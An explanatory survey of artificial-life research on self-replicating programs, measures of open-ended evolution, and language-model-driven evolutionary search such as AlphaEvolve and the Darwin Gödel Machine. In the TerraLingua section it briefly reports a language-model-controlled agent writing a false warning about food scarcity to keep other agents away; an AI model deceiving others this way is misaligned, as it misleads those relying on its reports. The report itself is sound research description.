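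In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. They used a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or mark the ends of a loop. In each round, the programs pair up at random. The computer joins the two programs in a pair, runs the result for a limited time, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. There is no fitness function. The programs change by overwriting themselves and each other, and through a few random mutations.

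In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One of them, without its inactive bytes, looks like this:

```
[[{.>]-]        ]-]>.{[[
```

The program copies itself in its inner loop, where { moves the writing pointer one place left, the full stop copies a byte, and > moves the reading pointer one place right. Both pointers start at the beginning of the joined programs, so the first move left wraps the writing pointer round to the far end. From there the program fills its partner with its own bytes in reverse order. Because the program is a palindrome, the reversed copy is identical to the original.

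Copiers also arose in other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ is 60 bytes, which may be too long to appear by chance.

Takeovers were about as common without random mutations, and only three runs in 1,000 had one in the first 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers came mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other, not from lucky starting programs or mutations. However, they could detect a copier only after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, from the same Google team, developed a test for individual programs and compared the soup with simple random sampling:

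| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as in a soup shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the length of a program, so it can place one pointer at the start of the partner. The last two methods use only a little human knowledge of the language, and they easily beat the soup. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to discover a copier. But a copier needs interaction to spread, because it can do so only by overwriting other programs.

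### Copying and solving problems at the same time

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues combined a random start with tasks like Avida's. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. A correct answer made a program more likely to run with a partner, but the program still had to copy itself.

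The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. They displaced programs that could calculate, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes because they used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so the rest of the program could evolve to do arithmetic. One program that calculates n² uses the same two bytes in two ways. They are part of an address when the program is solving a problem, but when it is paired with another program, it jumps to a different starting point, from which the same bytes are the copying instruction.

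Stepping stones again helped programs solve harder tasks. Groups that never exchanged programs solved only linear tasks, while those that took 5% of their partners from the whole population also solved quadratic and some cubic ones. Assigning the entire population to one task did not help, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers.

Self-copying made the tasks harder, however, so having the system copy the programs works better if only the solutions matter. In one comparison, populations solved quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, and cubic tasks in 21% to 31%, when the system did the copying. When programs had to copy themselves, the figures were about 50% to 60% and 4% to 7%.

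Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave similar programs a limited supply of energy. Each instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy runs faster. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. Although stealing gains energy immediately, it became rare, even when programs met at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. Jha and colleagues explain that heavy stealing drains the energy both programs need, so a program that steals may run out before it finishes copying itself. They call programs that do not steal cooperative, although these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

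### How complicated the programs became

Tierra produced the longest programs, which grew to more than 23,000 instructions in one run that favoured large size. However, Standish's counts show that a long program may have very little working code.

In Avida, Lenski and colleagues traced a population whose winning program had 83 instructions and performed all nine logic operations. Across the 23 successful populations, the first programs to perform the EQU operation had 49 to 356 instructions, and EQU depended on 17 to 43 of them. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. The evolved program that seemed to need only 17 turned out to contain backups, which the researchers had missed because they disabled one instruction at a time.

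Cicala and colleagues' programs could not grow beyond 32 bytes. In larger experiments with 64 groups, some programs still copied themselves and calculated sixth-degree polynomials on a processor with no multiplication instruction.

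## Has any artificial system shown open-ended evolution?

Tierra's programs stopped gaining working code, and Cicala and colleagues' programs had no room to grow beyond 32 bytes. Researchers in artificial life have long wanted a system that keeps producing new and meaningful things, as life on Earth seems to have done for more than three billion years. A single self-contained program, Geb, meets this goal by one well-established statistical test. However, the test measures how long new genes last but not what they do, and other definitions of open-ended evolution give different answers.

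### New kinds of things

In artificial life, open-ended evolution usually means the continual production of new kinds of things. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Alastair Channon (2024) lists four versions that came out of a series of workshops: the ongoing appearance of interesting new entities and interactions, of new ways of evolving, of major transitions such as the one from single cells to animals, and of new meanings. Channon considers new entities and interactions the foundation for new ways of evolving and for major transitions, so testing starts there.

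The word "interesting" is hard to define. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats itself, and its numbers eventually exceed any given level of complexity. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, point out that a program that lists every possible string in order satisfies a simple formal definition of open-ended evolution, in which a more complex output always comes later. They therefore add the condition that complexity must not keep falling back. Counting fails this stricter test because a simple number, such as a power of two, always comes after a complex one.

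### Counting what lasts

In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and others tried to measure useful novelty directly. They reasoned that a useful innovation should last. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) attached a counter to every component of a system, which could be a gene, a complete set of genes or a family of species. The counter goes up by one for each time step in which the component exists. Four statistics follow from these counters:

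- Diversity is the number of components that exist now.
- Total activity is the sum of their counters.
- Mean activity is total activity divided by diversity.
- New activity is the activity of components that have lasted just long enough to count as useful, divided by diversity.

The results fall into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
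| 2. Bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

Total activity proves little by itself. In a world with five genes that never change, it still rises by five at every step, so the test also requires new useful components to keep appearing.

A component can also persist by luck. To correct for this, researchers run a "shadow" population alongside the real one. It has a birth or a death whenever the real one does, but the individuals that reproduce or die are picked at random. In Channon's version, the shadow is reset to a copy of the real population after each measurement. A gene gains a point if it survives only in the real population, loses a point if it survives only in the shadow, and gains nothing if it survives in both.

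Bedau and colleagues found unbounded activity in the fossil record, but not in Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Channon built Geb, in which agents with evolved neural networks compete on a grid without a fitness function. According to Channon, Geb is the only self-contained artificial system to pass the version of the test that corrects for luck. Channon acknowledges that it soon becomes impractical to see what the agents are doing, and would like a system in which people can watch more complex behaviour evolve.

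The statistical test may be too easy to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley (1999) built toy models until one showed unbounded activity, but found the result so underwhelming as to conclude that open-ended evolution must involve something more. The later correction for individual genes made false positives less likely. Stout and Spector tried to pass the corrected test with random drift, fixed fitness functions and fitness functions that changed at intervals, and all failed.

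### The Tree of Life Simulation

In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (2026), Théo de Pinho and Lana Sinapayen applied Channon's procedure to Sinapayen's Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents live on a 50 × 50 grid, where they move, eat one another and clone themselves. They inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the energy they give each offspring, as well as sensors that determine which prey they can detect. De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene, and ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each.

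| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Total activity grows without limit | Yes in 8 runs, no in 4, unclear in 8 |
| Total and median activity, corrected for luck, grow without limit | No in all 20 runs |
| New useful genes keep appearing | No in all 20 runs |

The corrected totals fell below zero, so genes lasted no longer than they would have by chance. The eight passes are therefore weak evidence, since a fixed set of genes would also pass that test. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye and note that the outcome might differ for whole agents or species.

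### An observer who is surprised and learns

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by its effect on an observer. A system produces a sequence of items, and the observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

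```
Novel:      for every t and every T > t, there is a later T'
            with L(t, T') > L(t, T)
Learnable:  for every t < t' < T, L(t', T) < L(t, T)
```

In other words, there is always a later item that is harder to predict than the ones before it, but seeing more items always improves the predictions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory whose later papers would surprise a student today, although each paper makes the next easier to understand.

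A random-number generator that produces fair bits fails because it is not novel. An observer who does not know that the bits are fair can learn this, which reduces the error for a while, but at any given moment all future bits are equally hard to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels has the opposite problem, because each channel is a surprise but earlier ones do not help to predict it.

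Rule 30 also fails, for reasons that depend on the observer. Here each item is one row of the pattern grown from a single black cell, and the error is the number of cells the observer predicts wrongly. An observer who knows the rule and has unlimited time predicts every row perfectly, so the error is always zero and neither condition holds. For an observer who knows the rule but can compute only 1,000 steps ahead, rows beyond that distance get harder to predict because they contain increasing numbers of disordered cells, so the pattern is novel. But seeing 2,000 rows instead of 1,000 does not help this observer predict row one million, so the pattern is not learnable. For an observer who sees only the centre column and finds no regularity in it, Rule 30 is no different from the random bits.

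Some existing systems qualify as open-ended. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its play improved. However, it plays only Go, and an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in it. The conditions must hold at all future times, which no experiment can check, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to some time limit. Their example of such a system is AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

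No definition of open-endedness is generally accepted. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes one based on whether continual improvement in performance requires a steady supply of new information.

### Searching without a fixed goal

A genetic algorithm with a fixed fitness function stops improving once it reaches the best possible score, and it often gets stuck before then. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed rewarding candidates for being different instead. Their method, novelty search, describes each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers. The candidate's novelty score is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar few in the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Selection then uses this score in place of fitness.

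In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley compared an ordinary fitness function with novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. The fitness function rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, but the maze had dead ends near the exit, so the search got stuck in them and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search rewarded robots for ending up where few others had been, regardless of their distance from the exit, and solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

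This worked partly because Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by the robot's final position. A walled maze has a limited number of different places to end up, including the exit, so novelty runs out once robots have reached every part of the maze. If the outer wall had a gap, robots could find new places to end up for ever by wandering further away.

POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, avoids a fixed task by evolving tasks together with the agents that solve them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and the tasks are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The method repeats these steps:

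1. Mutate existing courses, and keep new ones that are different from earlier courses and neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Try walkers on one another's courses, and transfer a walker to any course where it does better than the current one.

The transfers matter because a skill learned on one course may be needed on another. POET solved courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly. Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer, but only for a time. The course encoding allows only certain kinds of terrain, so the search will level off once the walkers can cross them all. *TerraLingua* (2026) also sets no objectives in advance for its community of language-model agents.

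### Neural automata that compete or copy themselves

Berdica and colleagues selected for novelty to keep their competing neural networks from stalling. Each network adjusts its weights by gradient descent to occupy more of a shared grid. Without intervention, one network often takes over, or the grid freezes or turns into noise. The researchers therefore evolved a population of worlds, each a grid with its competing networks, using 30 worlds in one experiment. They scored each world's novelty from measurements such as the share of the grid each network held and how often cells passed from one network to another. They added points if a world's images looked different from those of the others, and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring worlds with mutated copies of the highest-scoring ones.

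Over several hundred rounds, the worlds produced regular waves, moving shapes with stable borders and active interiors, and clusters that sent out small groups of cells to settle elsewhere. The researchers had not specified any of these patterns. However, the outer search kept novelty going by using measurements they had chosen, and competition inside each world did not sustain it alone. The examples show that varied behaviour appeared during these runs, but not that it would keep appearing indefinitely.

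*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) used no fitness score. Each cell has its own small neural network with 44 adjustable numbers, and occasionally takes a mutated copy of a living neighbour's network. In 20 of 24 long runs on 200 × 200 grids, the population survived for all 1,000 generations. When diversity in the cells' visible states rose, diversity in their networks tended to collapse, and vice versa.

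Survival alone does not show open-ended evolution, and the measure of visible diversity could not have detected it. Jain and colleagues rounded each state to one decimal place, which left only 6 or 11 possible kinds of cell, depending on the type of network. Once all of those have appeared, the measure cannot register any new kinds.

### Hash Chemistry

Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry tries to avoid such a ceiling. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. In the latest version, which Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) describe in *Hash Chemistry*, each cell of a grid is either empty or holds one of 1,000 types, and a connected group of filled cells counts as an individual. Evolution proceeds by contests:

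1. Pick two filled cells at random and find the groups they belong to.
2. Use the hash function to give each group a score between 0 and 1.
3. Copy the group with the higher score to the place where the other one is, with some random mutations and cell deaths.

The best of n random numbers between 0 and 1 falls short of 1 by about 1/n on average. There are 1,000 possible groups of one cell, so the best should score about 0.999. There are four million possible groups of two touching cells, so the best of these should score about 0.99999975. The number of possible groups always grows with group size, so larger groups may score higher still. Horiguchi and Sayama call this expansion a "cardinality leap".

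The hash function can be used to compare groups of any size, so nobody has to invent a new goal when evolution reaches the old one. But getting a high score is not a useful task, since a group that does so is not good at anything else, and changing one cell gives a group an unrelated score. Horiguchi and Sayama also distinguish the score from biological fitness, because a group's success depends on how much room it has and what its neighbours do to it.

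In runs of 2,000 steps on a 100 × 100 grid, groups grew larger when only nearby groups could compete. More kinds of group appeared when a hash of both groups together decided about 40% of the contests. The combined hash allows circular relationships, as in rock-paper-scissors, which prevent one group from beating all the others.

In longer runs on grids of up to 300 × 300 cells, new kinds of group kept appearing, but the average group size stayed at two or three cells even after 20,000 steps. On grids of 320 × 320 and larger, one group grew to fill about two-thirds of the grid in 50% to 70% of runs. This happened because the program chooses competitors by picking cells instead of groups, so a larger group enters more contests and has more chances to copy itself. High scores were not the cause, and average scores tended to fall as average sizes rose.

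To check the effect of the grid's edges, Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite sides so that a growing group never ran into a border. Runaway growth then happened in 29 of 30 runs, including on small grids. Horiguchi and Sayama use size only as a simple stand-in for complexity, and the experiments do not show that the runaway groups are more intricately organised.

### Does open-endedness require undecidability?

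If an algorithm could identify every future success of an evolving system, there might be a limit to how surprising those successes could be. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about deterministic systems with infinitely many possible states. They call a state adapted if a short program can use it to reconstruct the environment. An animal that finds food, for instance, must in some way carry information about where food is. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

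1. The rule, the starting state and the number of steps together determine every later state. The first two never change, so any further information in a late state comes from the number of steps.
2. Suppose an algorithm could list the times at which adapted states occur. The algorithm and the number i would then be enough to describe the ith of these times.
3. For infinitely many values of i, the digits of i have no pattern. In those cases, the description consists of a fixed algorithm and some patternless digits.
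4. The theorem uses measures of complexity that count structure and ignore randomness. By these measures, complexity keeps falling back to a low level, so the system is not open-ended in the strict sense.

It follows that no algorithm can list the times at which a strictly open-ended system reaches its adapted states. But undecidability does not guarantee open-endedness. Some questions about Rule 110 are undecidable, yet it produces nothing new from many starting rows. The theorem also does not apply directly to any program running on a real computer without outside input, because the computer has finite memory. A deterministic program on it must eventually halt or repeat, and in principle someone could follow it until it does.

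In December 2025, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, looked for experimental support. A random Boolean network is like a cellular automaton with irregular wiring. Each node is on or off, and it updates according to its own random rule and the nodes connected to it. López-Díaz and colleagues ran networks of 100 nodes for a million steps and measured

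Ω = sum of (time spent in each cycle × length of that cycle) / T²

where T is the number of steps. A network that spends the whole run in one cycle of ten configurations scores 10/1,000,000, or almost zero. Noise that never settles into a cycle scores zero.

Ordinary networks scored close to zero because each settled into one cycle. Among uniformly built networks with few connections, those that occasionally switched at random between sets of rules scored highest. Among those with many connections, networks with rules based on the logic of possibility and necessity scored highest. The advantage of switching disappeared when the wiring was uneven and a random selection of nodes updated at each step. Random errors in the rules improved scores little in either case.

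López-Díaz and colleagues call the successful mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent", but every question about a finite network run for a million steps is decidable. Ω also rewards long cycles more than new ones. The times in the formula cannot add up to more than T, so the score cannot exceed the length of the longest cycle divided by T. A network that visits thousands of different short cycles therefore scores close to zero. When López-Díaz and colleagues applied Ω to cellular automata, Rules 90 and 150 scored highly although both are easy to predict, while the universal Rule 110 scored lower. They present Ω as a measure of only one aspect of open-endedness, and their study does not test the theorem.

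### Why most systems stall

One common explanation is that a fixed environment runs out of challenges. AdA provides some support, because agents learned to handle a wider range of situations when they trained on more tasks. Larger neural networks had the same effect, so the environment was not the only limit.

Organisms change their own surroundings, which might create new challenges without a designer. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) tested this idea after an earlier experiment without a fitness function. In 7 of that experiment's 12 runs, at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations, but the organisms' complexity levelled off in every run. Sharma then let organisms release a lasting chemical into their environment. In ten comparison runs, organisms used the energy needed to release the chemical but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, complexity was the same in both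 groups. The organisms' behaviour had not responded to the chemical at all, so the result shows only that a changeable environment is not enough if organisms ignore it. In two short preliminary trials that also protected new species from immediate competition, the groups began to differ.

Fixed rules and encodings impose another limit. A ring of w black or white cells has 2^w configurations, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 2^w steps, or 1,024 steps for ten cells. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), Adams, Zenil and colleagues looked for automata that run longer than this without repeating and have histories that no single fixed rule could produce. They let an automaton switch among the 256 simplest rules under the influence of an environment, and compared three ways of doing so. All three sometimes met both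 conditions, but the effect held up in larger automata only when the rule changes depended on the automaton's own configuration. Changing the rules only postpones repetition, because a finite automaton and a finite environment that follow deterministic rules must eventually repeat together. Sharma plans to let the physical laws of simulated worlds evolve, but has not yet reported results. Some theorists doubt that any such change would be enough, because they believe that only living organisms can be open-ended.

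Limited size is the explanation that has been tested most directly. In *Maximum Individual Complexity Is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon enlarged Geb's world and raised the maximum number of neurons per agent. Either change alone soon stopped increasing complexity. With both changes, the complexity of the most complex agents kept rising as far as the experiments went, in runs that took years of computing time. But it rose only with the logarithm of the system's size. If making the world ten times as large adds a certain amount of complexity, adding the same amount again takes a world a hundred times the original size.

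## What changes when evolutionary search is combined with language models?

Classical evolutionary search changes programs at random and usually breaks them, which is why Tierra needed a special language. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models to make the changes instead. The model reads a program and writes an edit that is likely to make sense, and a computer then tests the result as before. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits Joel Lehman and colleagues with first showing that this method can solve tasks unlike those in the model's training data.

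An edit to a program that trains a neural network shows the difference:

```
before   optax.adam(learning_rate)
after    optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

The new line has 20 extra characters and uses a variant of the same training method that also keeps the network's weights small. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so the chance of typing these 20 at random is less than one in 10^39. Classical methods can improve on these odds by swapping whole instructions, but people have to design those mutations by hand for each kind of problem. A language model was trained on many programs that use both versions of the line, so it can make the change in one step.

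### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which Google DeepMind built. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others that may provide ideas.
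2. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores, and any instructions or background from the user.
3. Ask a language model for an edit. The model usually answers with blocks that give the exact lines to replace and the new lines.
4. Apply the edit, run the new program and score it. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail quickly.
5. Add promising programs to the database with their scores.

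The database has to preserve variety, or the search would soon produce only minor changes to one program. AlphaEvolve combines two older ideas to do this. It keeps several separate populations, and it uses MAP-Elites, a method that groups candidates by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program does not have to compete with a long one.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve's edits came from two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer but better suggestions. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions of suggestions to improve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions, so it can use much slower tests, up to about 100 hours of computing per candidate.

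### What AlphaEvolve has found

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a method that takes 48, using complex numbers. The saving grows with larger matrices, because a 64 × 64 matrix can be treated as a 4 × 4 table of smaller matrices, which can be divided the same way. After three levels, the new method takes 48³ = 110,592 multiplications instead of 49³ = 117,649, or 6% fewer. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work when the entries are themselves matrices.

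AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 combinations of sizes. Here are some of the results:

| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

The evolved programs used gradient descent to search for ways of multiplying matrices, and AlphaEvolve improved this search rather than evolving the multiplication methods directly. It reached the version that Novikov and colleagues describe after 15 successive edits, which changed the training method, the starting values and the error measure.

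AlphaEvolve used a similar approach on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. Each evolved program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 non-overlapping spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592. In a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

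Ramsey numbers also suit this kind of search. In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, but a group of five can avoid both. One example of such a group proves that the Ramsey number for this case is more than five, and a computer can easily check the example. In 2026 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to improve lower bounds of this kind for larger cases. AlphaEvolve had already helped researchers show that some optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

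Some of the most useful results are in Google's own computing. One is a formula that helps to decide which machine in a data centre should run a new job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the highest score wins. A machine on which the job takes half of both scores −3. A machine on which it takes 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −5.25, because the job would leave a lot of memory that few other jobs could use. The formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%, and sped up another widely used piece of code by 32%. For a Google chip, it removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit, although other design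 software would have caught these too.

Unlike Thompson's circuit, the data-centre formula is easy to understand. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it, predict what it would do and correct it.

The user still has to turn a goal into a program and a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to start with code that already works but needs to perform better. AlphaEvolve also cannot work on problems that require a person to carry out experiments.

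### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved this software while leaving the model unchanged. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that a change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

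The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On 50 problems from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The best agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and made several attempts at a problem before choosing one. To find out what mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed:

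| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every change, SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 points for the full method. So self-modification helped, but most of the gain was possible without it. The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it was a weak comparison because it kept the latest working agent even when it was worse than the one before. The version that always picked the best agent is a better test of whether variety matters, and it fell about 10 points short of the full method on SWE-bench. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

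Some of the gain on Polyglot did not carry over to other problems. The agent that scored 38% on the 50 selected problems scored 30.7% on the whole collection, where the first agent scored 14.2%. Changing the language model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved software raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the agent evolved on Polyglot with two other models, it beat the first agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 points.

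The rules for choosing parents and keeping agents stayed fixed. Some later systems let agents change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions one such system, Hyperagents, where the procedure for making changes can itself change. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does.

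### Do these systems keep producing new things?

Like any search with a fixed goal, AlphaEvolve can run out of improvements. Kumar and colleagues tried to avoid this limit with Digital Red Queen, which evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete to crash one another. In each round, a language model rewrites programs until one does well against the winners of all previous rounds. That program then joins the opponents for the next round. MAP-Elites preserves variety within each round by sorting programs by how much memory they use and how many processes they start.

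Kumar and colleagues began with single rounds, in which each search had one human-written opponent. On average, programs that the model wrote without search beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written programs. After a separate search of 1,000 steps against each opponent, 89.1% of the human-written programs lost to at least one evolved program. But the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

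Over many rounds, the programs became better all-rounders, and one of them beat 80% of human-written programs. But across 96 separate runs with different starting programs, the winners behaved more and more alike, even though their code remained different. Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly over time, even though new opponents kept being added. This is partly because each new opponent makes less difference when there are already many others. The trend suggests that the programs would take an extremely long time to converge completely.

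The results of the battles were also more predictable than one might expect, given that small changes to a program can completely change the outcome. Finding a program's overall record usually means simulating hundreds of battles, but a simple statistical model given only a numerical summary of the code explained 46% of the variation in how many opponents a program could beat or tie with.

In *TerraLingua*, twenty agents, each controlled by the same language model, start on a 50 × 50 grid with no opponents to beat and no score to maximise. They must find food, and they live for at most 100 steps. They can send messages, share or steal energy, and have offspring that inherit a slightly changed list of personality traits. They can also leave notes that other agents can read and edit after the writer has died. The language model never changes, so anything that builds up over generations must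 do so through the traits and the notes.

Each version of the experiment had five runs of up to 3,000 steps:

| Version | Average steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

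Agents told to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to eat or reproduce. In the standard version, some notes built on earlier ones. One series began with records of first meetings and led to a detailed plan for sharing energy. In another, some agents ordered everyone to report to a "command hub", others answered with manifestos for freedom, and the orders then resumed. One agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep the others away.

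The number of notes does not measure novelty, since agents could write the same thing many times, so the researchers asked another language model to rate how much each note differed from earlier ones. But a note that differs from earlier ones can still repeat ideas from the human writing on which language models are trained. Manifestos and plans for sharing resources are common in that writing, so their appearance is weaker evidence of open-ended evolution than the appearance of parasites in Tierra, where the ancestor could only copy itself.

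### What does the evolutionary part contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. With the same amount of computing, this version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres. Because the model couldn't build on its own earlier work in this version, the test shows that accumulating improvements helps, but not that a population of competing programs is the best way to accumulate them.

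*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. It describes the use of AlphaProof Nexus on open problems in mathematics. The system writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the simplest version, a language model writes a partial proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If an attempt ends without a complete proof, the model adds notes about what it learned, and the next attempt starts from there. Several of these loops run in parallel without sharing information.

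The full version adds evolution and a specialised theorem prover, AlphaProof. Evolution needs a score that separates promising failed proofs from hopeless ones, but Lean only checks whether a proof is correct. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had another language model compare unfinished proofs, and turned its judgements into ratings like those of chess players. Ten loops share a database of these proofs and work mainly on the promising ones.

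The full version solved 9 of the 353 problems by Erdős and his colleagues that the team tried, for a few hundred dollars per problem. One was about the sums made by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to any large limit. The system proved that they do not.

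Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried the simplest version on the same nine problems, and it solved all of them. They compared costs in detail for six. On two of the harder ones, including the problem about sums, the full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simplest one. On the other four it cost about twice as much. Simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the team designed the project, but language models had since improved. The team expects the full version's advantage to shrink further.

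This comparison has two limits. The nine problems were the ones the full version had already solved, so we don't know how many of the other 344 the simple version might have solved. The full version also had AlphaProof, so its savings on the hard problems may not have come from evolution alone. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested another system, h1, on the same six problems. h1 solved five, but all its attempts at the problem about sums failed because Lean ran out of time.

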